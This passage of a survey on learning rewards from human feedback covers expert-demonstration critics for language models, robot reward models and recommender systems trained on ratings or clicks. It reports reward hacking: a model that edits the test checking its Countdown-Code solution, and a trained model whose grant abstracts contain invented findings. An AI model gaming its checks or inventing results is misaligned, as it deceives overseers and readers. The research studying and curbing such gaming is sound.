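When the demonstrations do include reasoning, a critic can judge the steps as well as the answer. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called R-AIRL, in which the critic estimates, at each token, the probability $D$ that the text so far is good reasoning. The reward for the token is

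$$v=\log\frac{D}{1-D},$$

which is 0 at a probability of 50% and 2.2 at 90%. In the sparse version the critic scores only the last token, in the interval version every fifteenth, and in the dense version all of them. Training then averages the rewards over the whole text and gives every token the same GRPO score. Even the dense version therefore doesn't reinforce good steps separately from bad ones in the same answer.

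A critic that only had to separate expert texts from the model's could rely on style. Fanconi and colleagues therefore count the model's text as good if its final answer agrees with the expert's, and as bad otherwise. They also corrupt expert texts by changing numbers or flipping plus and minus signs, and add these to the bad examples so that some bad examples are written in the expert's style.

The experiments used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, trained on school mathematics (GSM8K), questions from many academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) and medical exam questions (MedReason). The table gives the average accuracy of the three models.

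| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MedReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the full reasoning | 71.1 | 49.7 | 70.8 |
| R-AIRL, sparse | 85.6 | 49.1 | 71.2 |
| R-AIRL, interval | 78.1 | 46.9 | 70.6 |
| R-AIRL, dense | 64.2 | 45.6 | 71.2 |
| Outcome check | 88.0 | 53.0 | 74.6 |

Fanconi and colleagues report that R-AIRL beat imitation in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, and that the outcome check did best in all nine. The version of R-AIRL with only a sparse reward also beat imitation in seven, but most of its gains outside GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems, were under 2 points, which is within the margin of error. It closed most of the gap between imitation and the outcome check on GSM8K and almost none of it elsewhere.

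The dense, step-by-step reward made training less stable. One model's accuracy on GSM8K was 38.4% with it, compared with 70.1% with imitation. The dense reward may be more useful for finding mistakes. When Fanconi and colleagues planted an error in a correct solution, the reward dropped most sharply within seven tokens of the error in 55% to 81% of cases, compared with about a third by chance. But the planted errors were changed numbers and operators, which the critic had also seen in training, so real mistakes may be harder to locate.

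### Does the critic learn correctness or style?

Fanconi and colleagues tested this by removing their safeguards, the answer match and the corrupted texts, from the training of a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Without either, the reward's correlation with correctness was only 0.18, and the trained model scored 31%. Adding the answer match raised the correlation to 0.47 and the score to 56%. Adding the corrupted texts as well raised the correlation to 0.54 but hardly changed the score.

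Most of the benefit therefore came from matching the expert's final answer, which is almost an outcome check. If the expert's answer is correct, sorting texts by whether they agree with it gives the same labels as an answer key. The critic then learns an approximation of the outcome check, which would explain why the actual check did better every time. R-AIRL needs no separate program to judge answers, but it needs tasks where two final answers can be matched.

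In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a critic without an answer match. The critic compared a model's repairs of faulty programs with repairs by human programmers. When the critic was the only source of reward, the model learned to make small edits, as people do, but didn't fix more bugs. The small size of human edits is visible in every demonstration, but the critic would have to infer that the edits are also correct. In a separate experiment with short stories, a critic that read the full text relied heavily on length.

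Bou and colleagues got much better results from a critic that sees a question and a single answer, with no expert answer to compare it with. Their tasks were four-digit multiplication, Countdown-Code (an arithmetic puzzle that the model solves by editing a small program), and working out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure.

| Accuracy (%) | Imitation | Smaller critic | Larger critic | Outcome check |
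|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.5 | 86.1 (0.6B) | 94.9 (4B) | 93.8 |
| Countdown-Code | 44.9 | 71.8 (1.7B) | 87.8 (32B) | 85.8 |
| Molecular formulas | 94.5 | 77.3 (8B) | 81.6 (32B) | 67.9 |

The larger critics matched the outcome check on the first two tasks but needed more training steps. On the third, the critic did better than the check, perhaps because it rewarded near misses more than wild guesses. The check gives every wrong answer 0, so the model learns nothing from a group of eight failures. Imitation did best on this task, probably because the task requires little explicit reasoning.

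This is the strongest evidence that a critic can learn correctness from expert answers alone. It is also a favourable case, because a number or a formula leaves little room for style, so the critic has few ways other than correctness to recognise an expert answer. The critic's size also seems to matter. In Damani and colleagues' version of Countdown-Code, a critic the same size as the model did not meaningfully improve accuracy by itself. Bou and colleagues suggest that once a model has copied the superficial features of expert answers, a capable critic has to rely on deeper ones.

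The critic also has to keep learning. Bou and colleagues trained a model to write research abstracts, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as a fixed judge, and told the judge that the real abstracts were biomedical. The reward rose steadily, but 125 of the last 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With a critic that trained alongside the model, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical and stayed varied.

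In the hardest test, the model had to write an abstract for a medical research grant from its title alone. Biomedical researchers who saw a real abstract alongside a generated one mistook the generated one for the real one 55% of the time. The rate was 44% before training and between 21% and 37% for three leading commercial models. But the model had no research results to draw on, so any preliminary findings in its abstracts were invented. The critic rewarded findings that looked real, and the training had no way to check whether they were true.

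### Using demonstrations and checks together

Demonstrations can also protect a check from being gamed. Damani and colleagues multiply the two rewards:

$$R=\mathbf{1}[\text{the answer passes the check}]\times D(\text{answer}),$$

where $D$ is the critic's probability that the answer came from the demonstrations. Style then counts only if the answer passes. In bug fixing, this raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits small, while training on the check alone led the model to rewrite whole programs.

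The combination worked best on Countdown-Code, where the model can cheat by editing the test that checks its solution. When the check was the only reward, the model cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. With the critic, it cheated 1% of the time and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating. The model began to cheat around step 30, but the rate soon fell back to almost zero. Damani and colleagues think the rate fell because cheating had become much more common in the model's answers than in the demonstrations, so the critic could use it to recognise the model's answers.

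## Which sources of reward work best for robots?

A language model can write thousands of answers in minutes, and people can judge them by reading, but a robot has to act in the physical world before anyone can judge what it did. Each attempt takes time, someone usually has to put the objects back afterwards, and a bad attempt can damage the robot or its surroundings.

Good demonstrations are hard to give. People usually demonstrate by teleoperation, steering the robot remotely, and Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) note in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* that the controls often have fewer degrees of freedom than the robot. The recorded movement can then be much worse than the person intended. For example, someone using a clumsy joystick might leave a cup on the edge of a shelf. Even skilful demonstrations can mislead. Palan and colleagues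 cite a study in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they did.

Success labels are much easier to give, since anyone can see whether a drawer is open. But an untrained robot hardly ever opens the drawer, so nearly every attempt is labelled a failure and the robot has little to learn from. Reward models have the opposite problem, because they learn from recordings and most public recordings show only successes.

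### Why failures are missing, and why it matters

Developers collected most robot datasets for imitation learning, so they filtered out failed attempts as bad examples. Companies with large robot fleets record many failures but rarely release them. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) argues that this shortage of failure data makes today's reward models for robots score attempts too highly.

Tian and colleagues tested three such models on recordings from RoboArena, a project in which evaluators at several sites run robot policies and score each attempt from 0 to 100. One model, ReWiND, was trained on successful recordings and artificially altered copies of them. Another, GVL, prompts GPT-5 to estimate the robot's progress in each frame. The third, Dopamine, is a vision-language model (a network that takes both images and text as input) further trained to predict progress. They counted how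 often each model ranked two attempts at the same task in the same order as the evaluator's scores.

On picking up and placing objects, the models got 72% to 77% of pairs right. On tool use, such as erasing a whiteboard, they got 52% to 62% (guessing would get 50%). A pattern in the errors was that rewards kept rising during a mistake, because the robot still appeared to be getting closer to the end of the task. In one recording, a robot that had to lift a lid without touching a bowl knocked the lid into the bowl. In another, the robot spilled nuts beside the plate it was meant to pour them onto.

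Tian and colleagues then added failures to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of typical failures hardly helped. Adding recordings of the failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, where mistakes such as grabbing the wrong object are easy to see. On pouring and tool use, accuracy rose by about 10%, but only when the prompt also included a reward for each moment of a failed attempt. Instead of having people label each moment, Tian and colleagues had GPT-5 propose ten sets of rewards for each pair of attempts, and kept a set that agreed with the evaluator about which attempt was better. The experiment supports their case for collecting failures, but the examples came from the same tasks as the test, so it doesn't show whether failures on one task help with another.

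One objection is that cameras miss what matters, such as how hard the robot is gripping. Tian and colleagues reply that people judge these attempts well without that information. Another proposal is to write the conditions for success in a formal language and check them automatically. This would avoid the need for failure data, but such rules have been hard to extend to varied real-world conditions.

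### Direct labels of progress

*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi et al., 2019) introduced reward sketching, an early way to get more from each label. An annotator watches a recording and draws a curve that rises when the robot makes progress and falls when it loses ground. This labels every moment of the attempt, including the useful parts of a failed one. A reward model trained on the sketches can add rewards to older recordings, even ones made for other tasks.

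In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) give each attempt a single progress score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). They chose this scale after an experiment on three simulated tasks. Policies trained with reward models that predicted progress, either on a continuous scale or in five levels, did nearly as well as policies trained on the true success signal. Policies trained with a reward model that predicted only success or failure did much worse. One likely reason is that mistaking a near miss for a success adds the full reward on a two-level scale, but only one point on a five-level scale.

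Lee and colleagues mainly used recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot. These demonstrations are all successes, so a reward model could predict every label by always outputting 5. To prevent this, the researchers created failures from the successes in two ways.

The first way is to keep the recording and change the instruction. For example, a recording of a robot putting a pepper into a pot on the stove would show partial progress if the instruction had been to put the pepper on the shelf, and none if it had been to clean the pot. GPT-5 mini describes the recording and plans instructions for which it would score 1 to 4, a smaller language model writes them, and GPT-5 mini checks the results. The second way is to keep the instruction and cut the recording short, so that the robot appears to stop partway. Lee and colleagues also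 added RoboArena's attempts, which include real failures, and converted the evaluators' scores to the five-point scale.

This produced 45,072 training examples. A person checked every test example, leaving 2,831 from 23 sources. The table shows the average distance between the predicted and correct scores, so lower is better. The first results column weights each source equally.

| Reward model | All 23 sources | RoboArena only |
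|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward, 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, the starting point for RoboReward 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| RoboReward 4B without shortened recordings | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| RoboReward 4B without any manufactured failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

RoboReward 8B was the most accurate of the 22 models tested, although newer general-purpose models may do better. Removing manufactured failures from the training data raised the error (last row), but only on sources whose test failures came from the same manufacturing process. It made no real difference on RoboArena, the source with real failures and human scores. Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures, which come from a single type of robot, are not enough for a general reward model. That is plausible,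 but the benchmark can't show whether manufactured failures prepare a model for real ones on other robots.

### Learned rewards against human labels

A more direct test is to train a robot with each reward. Lee and colleagues took a policy that had learned from demonstrations and trained it on two new tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. In one condition, a person gave a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. In the others, a reward model scored the end of each attempt. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

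| Source of reward | Toy monkey | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human success labels | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Human labels did best on both tasks. With so few trials, chance could explain the gaps between human labels and RoboReward, but not the failure of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on the toy monkey. Although built for robotics, the model gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. When Lee and colleagues prompted it to describe the failed attempt, its description had the gripper closing around the handle and pulling, apparently because that is what usually happens next.

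These results best support a person's success label as the reward for teaching a robot one task, if the robot already succeeds sometimes. Labelling takes modest effort. Training lasted 6,000 steps and each attempt took at most 70, so the person had to judge at least 86 attempts per task. A reward model is more useful when a robot has to learn many tasks or when nobody can watch it.

### Adding comparisons to progress labels

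Progress labels are easy to produce for a successful recording because they can be based on time. If the recording has ten frames, one can label them 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 without asking anyone. This doesn't work for failures. If a robot carries a cup halfway to the shelf and drops it, the last frame may be no nearer to success than the first, and a label based on time would be wrong.

In *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), comparisons fill this gap. It is hard to say how much progress a failed attempt made, but a successful attempt at the same task was clearly better. The training data contain over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including failures without any progress labels. People did not make the comparisons. A program constructs them in three ways:

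- It pairs a better attempt with a worse one at the same task.
- It pairs recordings of two different tasks and prefers the one that matches the instruction.
- It plays part of a successful recording backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work, and prefers the original.

The reward model has three outputs, which estimate progress in each frame, whether the task is complete, and which of two recordings is better. Training minimises the sum of their losses:

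$$L=L_{\text{progress}}+L_{\text{success}}+L_{\text{comparison}} .$$

The progress output provides the reward. The comparisons affect it only through the network that all three outputs share. The progress labels give the reward a fixed zero and units, which comparisons alone don't provide.

Liang and colleagues measured each part's contribution using 976 new recordings from three institutions. They checked how consistently predicted progress rises over time in successful recordings, and how well the final rewards rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

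| Training | Rises with time in successes | Ranks attempts correctly | Gap between successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no recorded failures | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and recorded failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

If there are no ties, the ranking scores mean that the models ordered 66%, 77% and 82% of pairs correctly. Comparisons therefore help even when every recording is a success, and adding real failures helps further. The first column hardly changes, so a reward model can follow successful attempts almost perfectly and still be poor at spotting failures.

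In a second experiment, Liang and colleagues trained an ordinary vision-language model on 11,000 recordings of robot failures and corrections. It followed progress better than a version of Robometer that had not been trained on those recordings (0.73 against 0.65), but it ranked attempts far worse (0.10 against 0.44). Training Robometer on the same recordings raised its ranking score to 0.80, so examples from the robot's own setting still help even a general reward model.

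When trained on RoboReward's data, Robometer scored 0.55 for ranking, while RoboReward's two models scored 0.47 and 0.50. The difference is small, and the measure gives no credit for ties, which are common when a model can give only five scores. The advantage was larger on a real robot. Training with Robometer raised the success rate on a simple task from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward 4B. On a two-stage task, the success rate reached 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

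This experiment used a different robot and starting policy from those used by Lee and colleagues and with RoboReward's smaller model, so its success rates can't show how Robometer compares with human labels. Robometer also has no access to contact forces and may score rare kinds of failure incorrectly. Because its comparisons follow fixed rules, they can't reflect a preference the rules leave out, such as one for a gentle movement over a rough one when both succeed.

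### Rewards from successful demonstrations alone

General reward models need tens of thousands of recordings or more. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents FLORA, which learns a reward for one type of task from only five demonstrations. It needs so few because the reward is a short computer program rather than a large network.

FLORA first reduces each video to the movements of a few points on the gripper, the object and the target, measured relative to the objects, so the background and camera angle matter much less. A language model then writes a program that turns these movements into a progress score, and a search procedure tunes the program's numbers, such as how close the gripper must be to count as aligned. These two steps repeat until the scores fit the demonstrations well, and the robot doesn't have to move while they run.

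The progress score serves as the potential in potential shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged because the added rewards cancel over a run. Because they cancel, however, a robot that lifts an object, carries it to the target and drops it at the last moment ends with almost the same total reward as one that never touched the object. Xu and colleagues therefore divide the progress score into milestones that count as reached even if the robot later fails, and they report a proof that the optimal policy still doesn't change.

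FLORA was tested on eight simulated tasks and on three with a real robot arm: inserting a peg, opening a box and unscrewing a light bulb. It ranked attempts better than the reward models it was compared with and sped up training. The same program worked with new positions, camera angles and objects. By comparison, Xu and colleagues say an earlier system needed more than 200 hours of demonstrations for tasks such as folding a T-shirt.

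FLORA needs little data, but its shaping only guides the robot towards success. It therefore combines demonstrations with a direct label for whether the robot succeeded, and its guarantee against reward hacking depends on the accuracy of that label. Each type of task also needs its own program, and a person or detector has to mark the relevant objects first. Damage that doesn't move the tracked points, such as a scratch, wouldn't affect the shaping.

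Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, also use only successes but drop progress scores altogether. They argue that progress has no clear meaning once something has gone wrong. Spilled liquid, for example, corresponds to no stage of a successful attempt. Their model instead predicts how the scene would change over the next few moments if the attempt were going well, and compares this with what happened. Both changes are lists of numbers that summarise the images. If $a$ is the cosine of the angle between the actual and the predicted change, and $\rho$ is the ratio of their sizes, the reward is

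$$r=a\,m-0.3\,(1-m),\qquad m=e^{-|\log\rho|},$$

with values outside the range from −1 to 1 cut off. A movement that matches the prediction earns 1. One in the right direction but of half the expected size has $m=0.5$ and earns 0.35. Standing still earns about −0.3, and a movement of the right size in the opposite direction earns −1. The reward can thus fall after a mistake even though the model has never trained on a failure. However, the model predicts a single change in each situation, so a robot that finds a different but equally good way to do the task would score badly.

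### Demonstrations first, comparisons second

Palan and colleagues' method, DemPref, first uses demonstrations to find roughly the right reward, then uses comparisons to refine it. This order worked best in Jeon and colleagues' simulations, and it suits robots because people can usually compare two attempts more accurately than they can steer a robot.

DemPref assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the gripper's average distance from the goal and its height above the table. It starts with all weight vectors $w$ of length at most 1 equally likely. After demonstrations $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n$ with feature totals $\Phi(\xi_i)$, their probabilities become

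$$P(w\mid\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\beta\sum_{i=1}^{n}w\cdot\Phi(\xi_i)\Big).$$

This leaves out the Boltzmann formula's sum over all options, which makes the calculation simpler but somewhat less accurate. DemPref then generates pairs of trajectories for the person to compare, choosing each pair so that either answer would rule out as many of the remaining weight vectors as possible. It updates the probabilities after each answer.

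In simulation, ten comparisons after a single demonstration gave as accurate a reward as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in Lunar Lander and 20 in a reaching task with a robot arm. Starting with three demonstrations instead of one improved the result in the first two tasks but worsened it in the reaching task, where good demonstrations are harder to produce. Poor demonstrations lead the algorithm to assign high probability to the wrong reward weights, which the comparisons then have to correct.

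Palan and colleagues also had 15 people teach a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person used one system that inferred the reward from five keyboard demonstrations and another, DemPref, that used one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The robot then performed the task in a changed setting.

Participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better and said they would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.02 for both). Many had struggled with the keyboard. In several cases, the demonstration-only system had given so much weight to avoiding the block that the arm didn't try to reach the goal when the block was closer. But participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use. Each comparison took about 45 seconds to generate, a total of 11 minutes of waiting, and one person found it hard to tell what they were being asked in the comparisons.

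Palan and colleagues chose the numbers of demonstrations and comparisons so that both systems worked about equally well for a simulated person. The difference therefore probably comes from how badly real people teleoperate a robot. Only the simulations provide evidence that the single demonstration helped, since nobody in the study used comparisons alone.

### What simulated feedback can and cannot settle

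Comparing many kinds of feedback with real people would be expensive, so researchers usually simulate the feedback. Metz and colleagues simulated six kinds in ten environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and highway driving. The six kinds were ratings; comparisons; demonstrations; corrections, in which the person improves on a given attempt; descriptions, which assign a reward to a group of similar situations and actions; and comparisons between two such groups. They generated 10,000 pieces of each kind of feedback per environment.

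Without noise, no kind of feedback was best in every environment. The two kinds based on descriptions generally led to the best policies, while demonstrations did best in a swimming task. Other kinds often matched or beat comparisons, the usual choice. In some environments, such as one with a four-legged robot, policies trained on any kind of feedback did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

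Noise affected some kinds of feedback more than others. Metz and colleagues added random errors to the true rewards before generating ratings, comparisons and descriptions. For demonstrations, they shifted the recorded situations and actions. The rewards learned from ratings and comparisons became much less accurate, while those learned from descriptions lost less accuracy. Rewards learned from demonstrations matched the true reward poorly even without noise, but changed less when it was added. Moderate noise sometimes led to better policies, particularly with corrections, perhaps because it kept the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences.

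The accuracy of a reward was also a poor predictor of how well the resulting policy performed. A humanoid robot performed almost as well as the expert with rewards that correlated poorly with the true ones, while the four-legged robot performed badly with rewards that correlated well. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between the accuracy of a reward model and the success of the resulting policy, but they compared more and less accurate models of one kind of label. Across different kinds of feedback, two rewards can differ greatly and still favour the same behaviour, as potential shaping shows.

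These experiments can't show which kind of feedback people give best, because the researchers decided how good each kind would be. The simulated demonstrations came from highly trained policies rather than from people using keyboards. The simulated descriptions used the average true reward of each group, which no person could calculate. People's mistakes may also be systematic rather than random. The same number of answers can also take different amounts of effort to collect. Collecting 10,000 comparisons is a large but feasible annotation project, while collecting 10,000 demonstrations on a physical robot may not be feasible.

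### Combining several kinds of feedback

Metz and colleagues also trained policies on the average of the six learned rewards. In one running task, the average did as well as the best single reward, but in a walking task it did no better than a typical one. One problem with averaging is that each reward model has its own scale, so a model that outputs large numbers can outweigh the others.

MAVRL, the method of Baur and colleagues, avoids this by learning one reward function from all the feedback. If $\mathcal D_1,\dots,\mathcal D_M$ are the sets of demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, Bayes' rule gives

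$$P(R\mid\mathcal D_1,\dots,\mathcal D_M)\;\propto\;P(R)\prod_{m=1}^{M}P(\mathcal D_m\mid R).$$

A reward function $R$ is therefore probable only if it fits every kind of feedback reasonably well. Calculating these probabilities exactly is impractical for all but tiny problems, so MAVRL trains a network to output a best estimate of the reward for each situation and action, along with how uncertain that estimate is. On small grid worlds, MAVRL performed as well as a standard method or better, in about a thirtieth of the computing time.

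The grid worlds show why combining feedback can help. A demonstration made the algorithm confident about the reward along the demonstrated path but left it uncertain about most other cells. Comparisons covered more of the grid but sometimes led the algorithm to overvalue cells that many trajectories passed through. Ratings identified the goal, and stops marked the places to avoid. All four types of feedback together gave the best or nearly the best policy in four of six environments. In Lunar Lander, demonstrations alone did better than the full combination.

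Part of the combination's advantage came from having more data, because it used all the feedback that the single kinds had used separately. When Baur and colleagues gave every method the same total number of answers, combinations still matched or beat the best single kind of feedback on the control tasks. On the small grids, using only one informative kind was often better.

The designer sets how much one demonstration counts against 25 comparisons indirectly, through the assumed reliability of each kind of feedback. The more reliable a person is assumed to be, the more the algorithm learns from each answer. Baur and colleagues tested what happens when these assumptions are wrong. With unreliable comparisons, ratings or stops, the combination kept at least 90% of its performance in the two main grid worlds, while methods that relied on a single unreliable kind fell to as little as 10%. With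 unreliable demonstrations, the combination fell to between 38% and 50%, about as low as when all four kinds were unreliable.

All of this feedback was simulated, but the same weakness appeared in Palan and colleagues' reaching task, where adding poor demonstrations made the learned reward worse. On real robots, demonstrations are also the feedback most likely to be poor. Baur and colleagues note that an algorithm can estimate each source's reliability along with the reward instead of fixing it in advance, which would matter most for people who are still learning to steer the robot.

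## Should recommender systems learn from ratings or from clicks?

Recommender systems choose which films, videos or posts to show each person. Robotics researchers usually have to simulate human feedback, but recommender systems receive large amounts of it from real people. Some of this feedback is direct labels, such as star ratings, but much more is implicit, such as clicks and viewing time, from which an algorithm has to infer what people wanted.

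Early research concentrated on ratings. In the Netflix Prize, teams competed to predict how many stars customers would give to films. *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?* (Zhao, Harper and colleagues, 2018) describes how researchers later turned to implicit feedback. Netflix engineers argued in 2012 that ranking films by predicted rating can leave out films that people want to watch but wouldn't rate highly. For example, someone might give five stars to a harrowing war documentary and still want a silly comedy on most evenings.

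Ratings are also scarce, because people have to stop and give them, whereas a system can record clicks, viewing times and purchases automatically. *BPR* (2012) presents a widely used method for learning from such records. It treats each item a person used as the winner of a comparison with each item they didn't use, and fits these comparisons with the same logistic curve as the Bradley-Terry model. This produces many comparisons without asking anyone a question, but it assumes that people chose not to use the other items, when they never saw most of them.

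The ratings people do give are noisy. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) found in *I Like It... I Like It Not* that people are inconsistent when they rate the same films again. This limits how accurately any model can predict ratings, since even perfect knowledge of someone's taste wouldn't predict a rating that changes from one week to the next. The rating model in Zhao and colleagues' experiment had a root-mean-square error of 0.96 stars on new ratings, and some of that error probably came from the raters' inconsistency.

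### Who rates, and who gets the chance to click

People mostly rate things they chose to watch or buy, so their ratings are a biased sample. Suppose 100 horror fans would give a film 5 stars and 900 other people would give it 2, for a true average of 2.3. If 50 of the fans and 10 of the others watch and rate the film, its average rating is 4.5. Collecting more ratings in the same way would leave the average at 4.5. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of chatbots are biased in the same way if satisfied users leave them more often than dissatisfied users do.

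Clicks have a similar bias because the system decides what people see. *Standing in Your Shoes* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) lists several known causes, including an item's position on the page, its popularity, and whether the system showed it at all. Items that start near the top get more clicks, so an algorithm that treats clicks as a measure of preference keeps them there.

Inverse-propensity weighting is the standard correction. The propensity $p_i$ is the chance that person $i$ noticed the item. If $c_i$ is 1 when the person clicked and 0 otherwise, the estimated share of $n$ people who would click after noticing the item is

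$$\hat r=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{c_i}{p_i}.$$

Each click counts for more if the person was unlikely to notice the item. Suppose 1,000 people open a page with video A at the top and video B at the bottom:

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a person notices it | 90% | 10% |
| Share who click if they notice it | 20% | 50% |
| Clicks | 180 | 50 |
| Weight of each click | 1.11 | 10 |
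| Weighted clicks | 200 | 500 |

Video A gets more than three times as many clicks as video B, but weighting the clicks gives estimates of 20% for A and 50% for B, which are the correct shares. The same method works for the horror film. Half of the fans rated it, so each of their ratings gets a weight of 2. One in 90 of the others rated it, so each of their ratings gets a weight of 90. The weighted ratings count as 100 fives and 900 twos, which average 2.3.

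Weighting reduces bias but adds noise. The standard error is about 1 percentage point for video A and 7 for video B, because the estimate for B depends on only 50 clicks that each count ten times. The estimate is also wrong if the propensities are wrong. If 20% of people noticed video B and the system assumed 10%, the estimate for B would be twice the true share. A platform can measure propensities by showing items in random positions to some users, although those users get worse recommendations. Weighting can't help with items the system never shows, because they have no clicks.

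Outsiders, or language models in their place, can label any item, including these, but their labels are guesses about someone else's taste. Lu and colleagues showed 19 assessors the ratings and short reviews that other people had given to 15 films, and asked them to guess how much each person would like other films. Assessors agreed 68% of the time when the guesses were reduced to two categories, and 38% of the time on the full five-point scale.

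### A field experiment with both kinds of feedback

Correcting for exposure still leaves the question of whether ratings or actions are the better target. Zhao and colleagues tested this on MovieLens, a website where people rate films and get recommendations. Between February and August 2017, 1,508 users who had accepted an invitation took part for at least a month. The site randomly assigned each of them to one of six recommenders:

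- The rating-trained system predicted how many stars the user would give each film.
- The action-trained system predicted whether the user would take a positive action, which meant giving a film at least 4 stars, opening its details or adding it to a wishlist.
- The two-factor blend combined these two predictions and adjusted their weights as users responded.
- The four-factor blend also used each film's release year and popularity.
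- The history-based blend used the same four factors but adapted their weights to the films it had already recommended to the user.
- The return-trained system had the same inputs as the history-based blend, but learned by trial and error on past data which recommendations led users to come back within a week.

The front page showed eight recommended films, and users could browse more on "explore" pages of 24. The table's action columns give the share of front-page views in which the user took at least one action of that kind. Negative actions were ratings of 3.5 stars or less and clicks on "not interested". An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the rating-trained system.

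| Recommender | Front-page views per user | Explore-page views per user | Positive action | Negative action | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating-trained | 9.6 | 41.8 | 0.074 | 0.020 | 2.89 |
| Action-trained | 13.1* | 72.6* | 0.147* | 0.052* | 3.03 |
| Two-factor blend | 14.1* | 48.4 | 0.133* | 0.049* | 3.00 |
| Four-factor blend | 13.9* | 63.8* | 0.125* | 0.047* | 2.78 |
| History-based blend | 9.6 | 41.4 | 0.140* | 0.061* | 3.17 |
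| Return-trained | 10.5 | 35.2 | 0.101 | 0.041* | 2.62 |

Training on actions rather than ratings roughly doubled the rate of positive actions but multiplied the rate of negative ones by 2.6. Users of the rating-trained system had 3.7 page views with a positive action for each one with a negative action, compared with 2.8 for the action-trained system. The action-trained system's recommendations were therefore somewhat less precise.

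Some of the extra activity may have reflected dissatisfaction. Users of the action-trained system opened 74% more explore pages, and across the experiment, users who opened more explore pages tended to be less satisfied. They may have been searching for something to watch without finding it. The two-factor blend kept most of the gain in positive actions without a significant rise in explore-page visits.

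None of the other systems differed significantly from the rating-trained one in user satisfaction. This is weak evidence that they were equally satisfying, because each survey question got only about 60 answers per recommender. If answers typically vary by about 1 point, the margin of error for the difference between two groups of 60 is about 0.36 points. The rating-trained and action-trained systems differed by 0.14 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

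Ratings and actions also overlapped, because ratings of 4 stars or more counted as positive actions. Users gave 41,651 such ratings during the experiment, opened 34,587 film pages and added films to wishlists 12,919 times, so ratings made up 47% of the positive actions. The action-trained system therefore learned partly from ratings. It also had an advantage on the main measure because, unlike the other system, it was trained to predict positive actions.

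MovieLens is also unusual because rating films is the main thing people do there. A year of training data contained 2.1 million ratings and 2 million positive actions, whereas on most platforms clicks vastly outnumber ratings. The experiment therefore barely tests the biggest practical advantage of clicks, their quantity.

The return-trained system was a test of whether return visits, a slower signal than clicks, would be a better guide. People might click on a bad recommendation, but they presumably come back to a site they like. The system didn't significantly increase return visits, though, and it had the lowest average satisfaction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that its simple linear model may have been too weak, and that people return for many reasons besides good recommendations.

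### Clicks that people regret

A click might not show what a user wanted, even if the system knew everything the user had noticed. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest wants more will refill the bowl, but the guest might prefer the host to take it away. Refilling the bowl would probably have been right if it had contained salad.

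Their model divides a person into an impulsive self and a considered self. The person looks at one item after another. After each item, the considered self still wants to continue with probability $q$. Until it has had enough, each item is worth $\bar v$ on average, and each item also costs $W$, the value of what the person could have done instead. The impulsive self keeps the person watching with probability $p$ after each item, whether or not the considered self wants to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's moreishness. The expected number of items is

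$$T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},$$

and the expected net benefit to the considered self is

$$S=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The first term in each formula covers the items that the considered self wanted, and the second the items watched after it wanted to stop. The person can foresee the average outcome, so they don't visit the platform if $S$ is negative.

Suppose $\bar v=2$ and $W=1$. The first four rows of the table show what happens when the platform makes its content more moreish, and the last row shows what happens when the content holds the person's considered interest for longer.

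| $q$ | $p$ | Items watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
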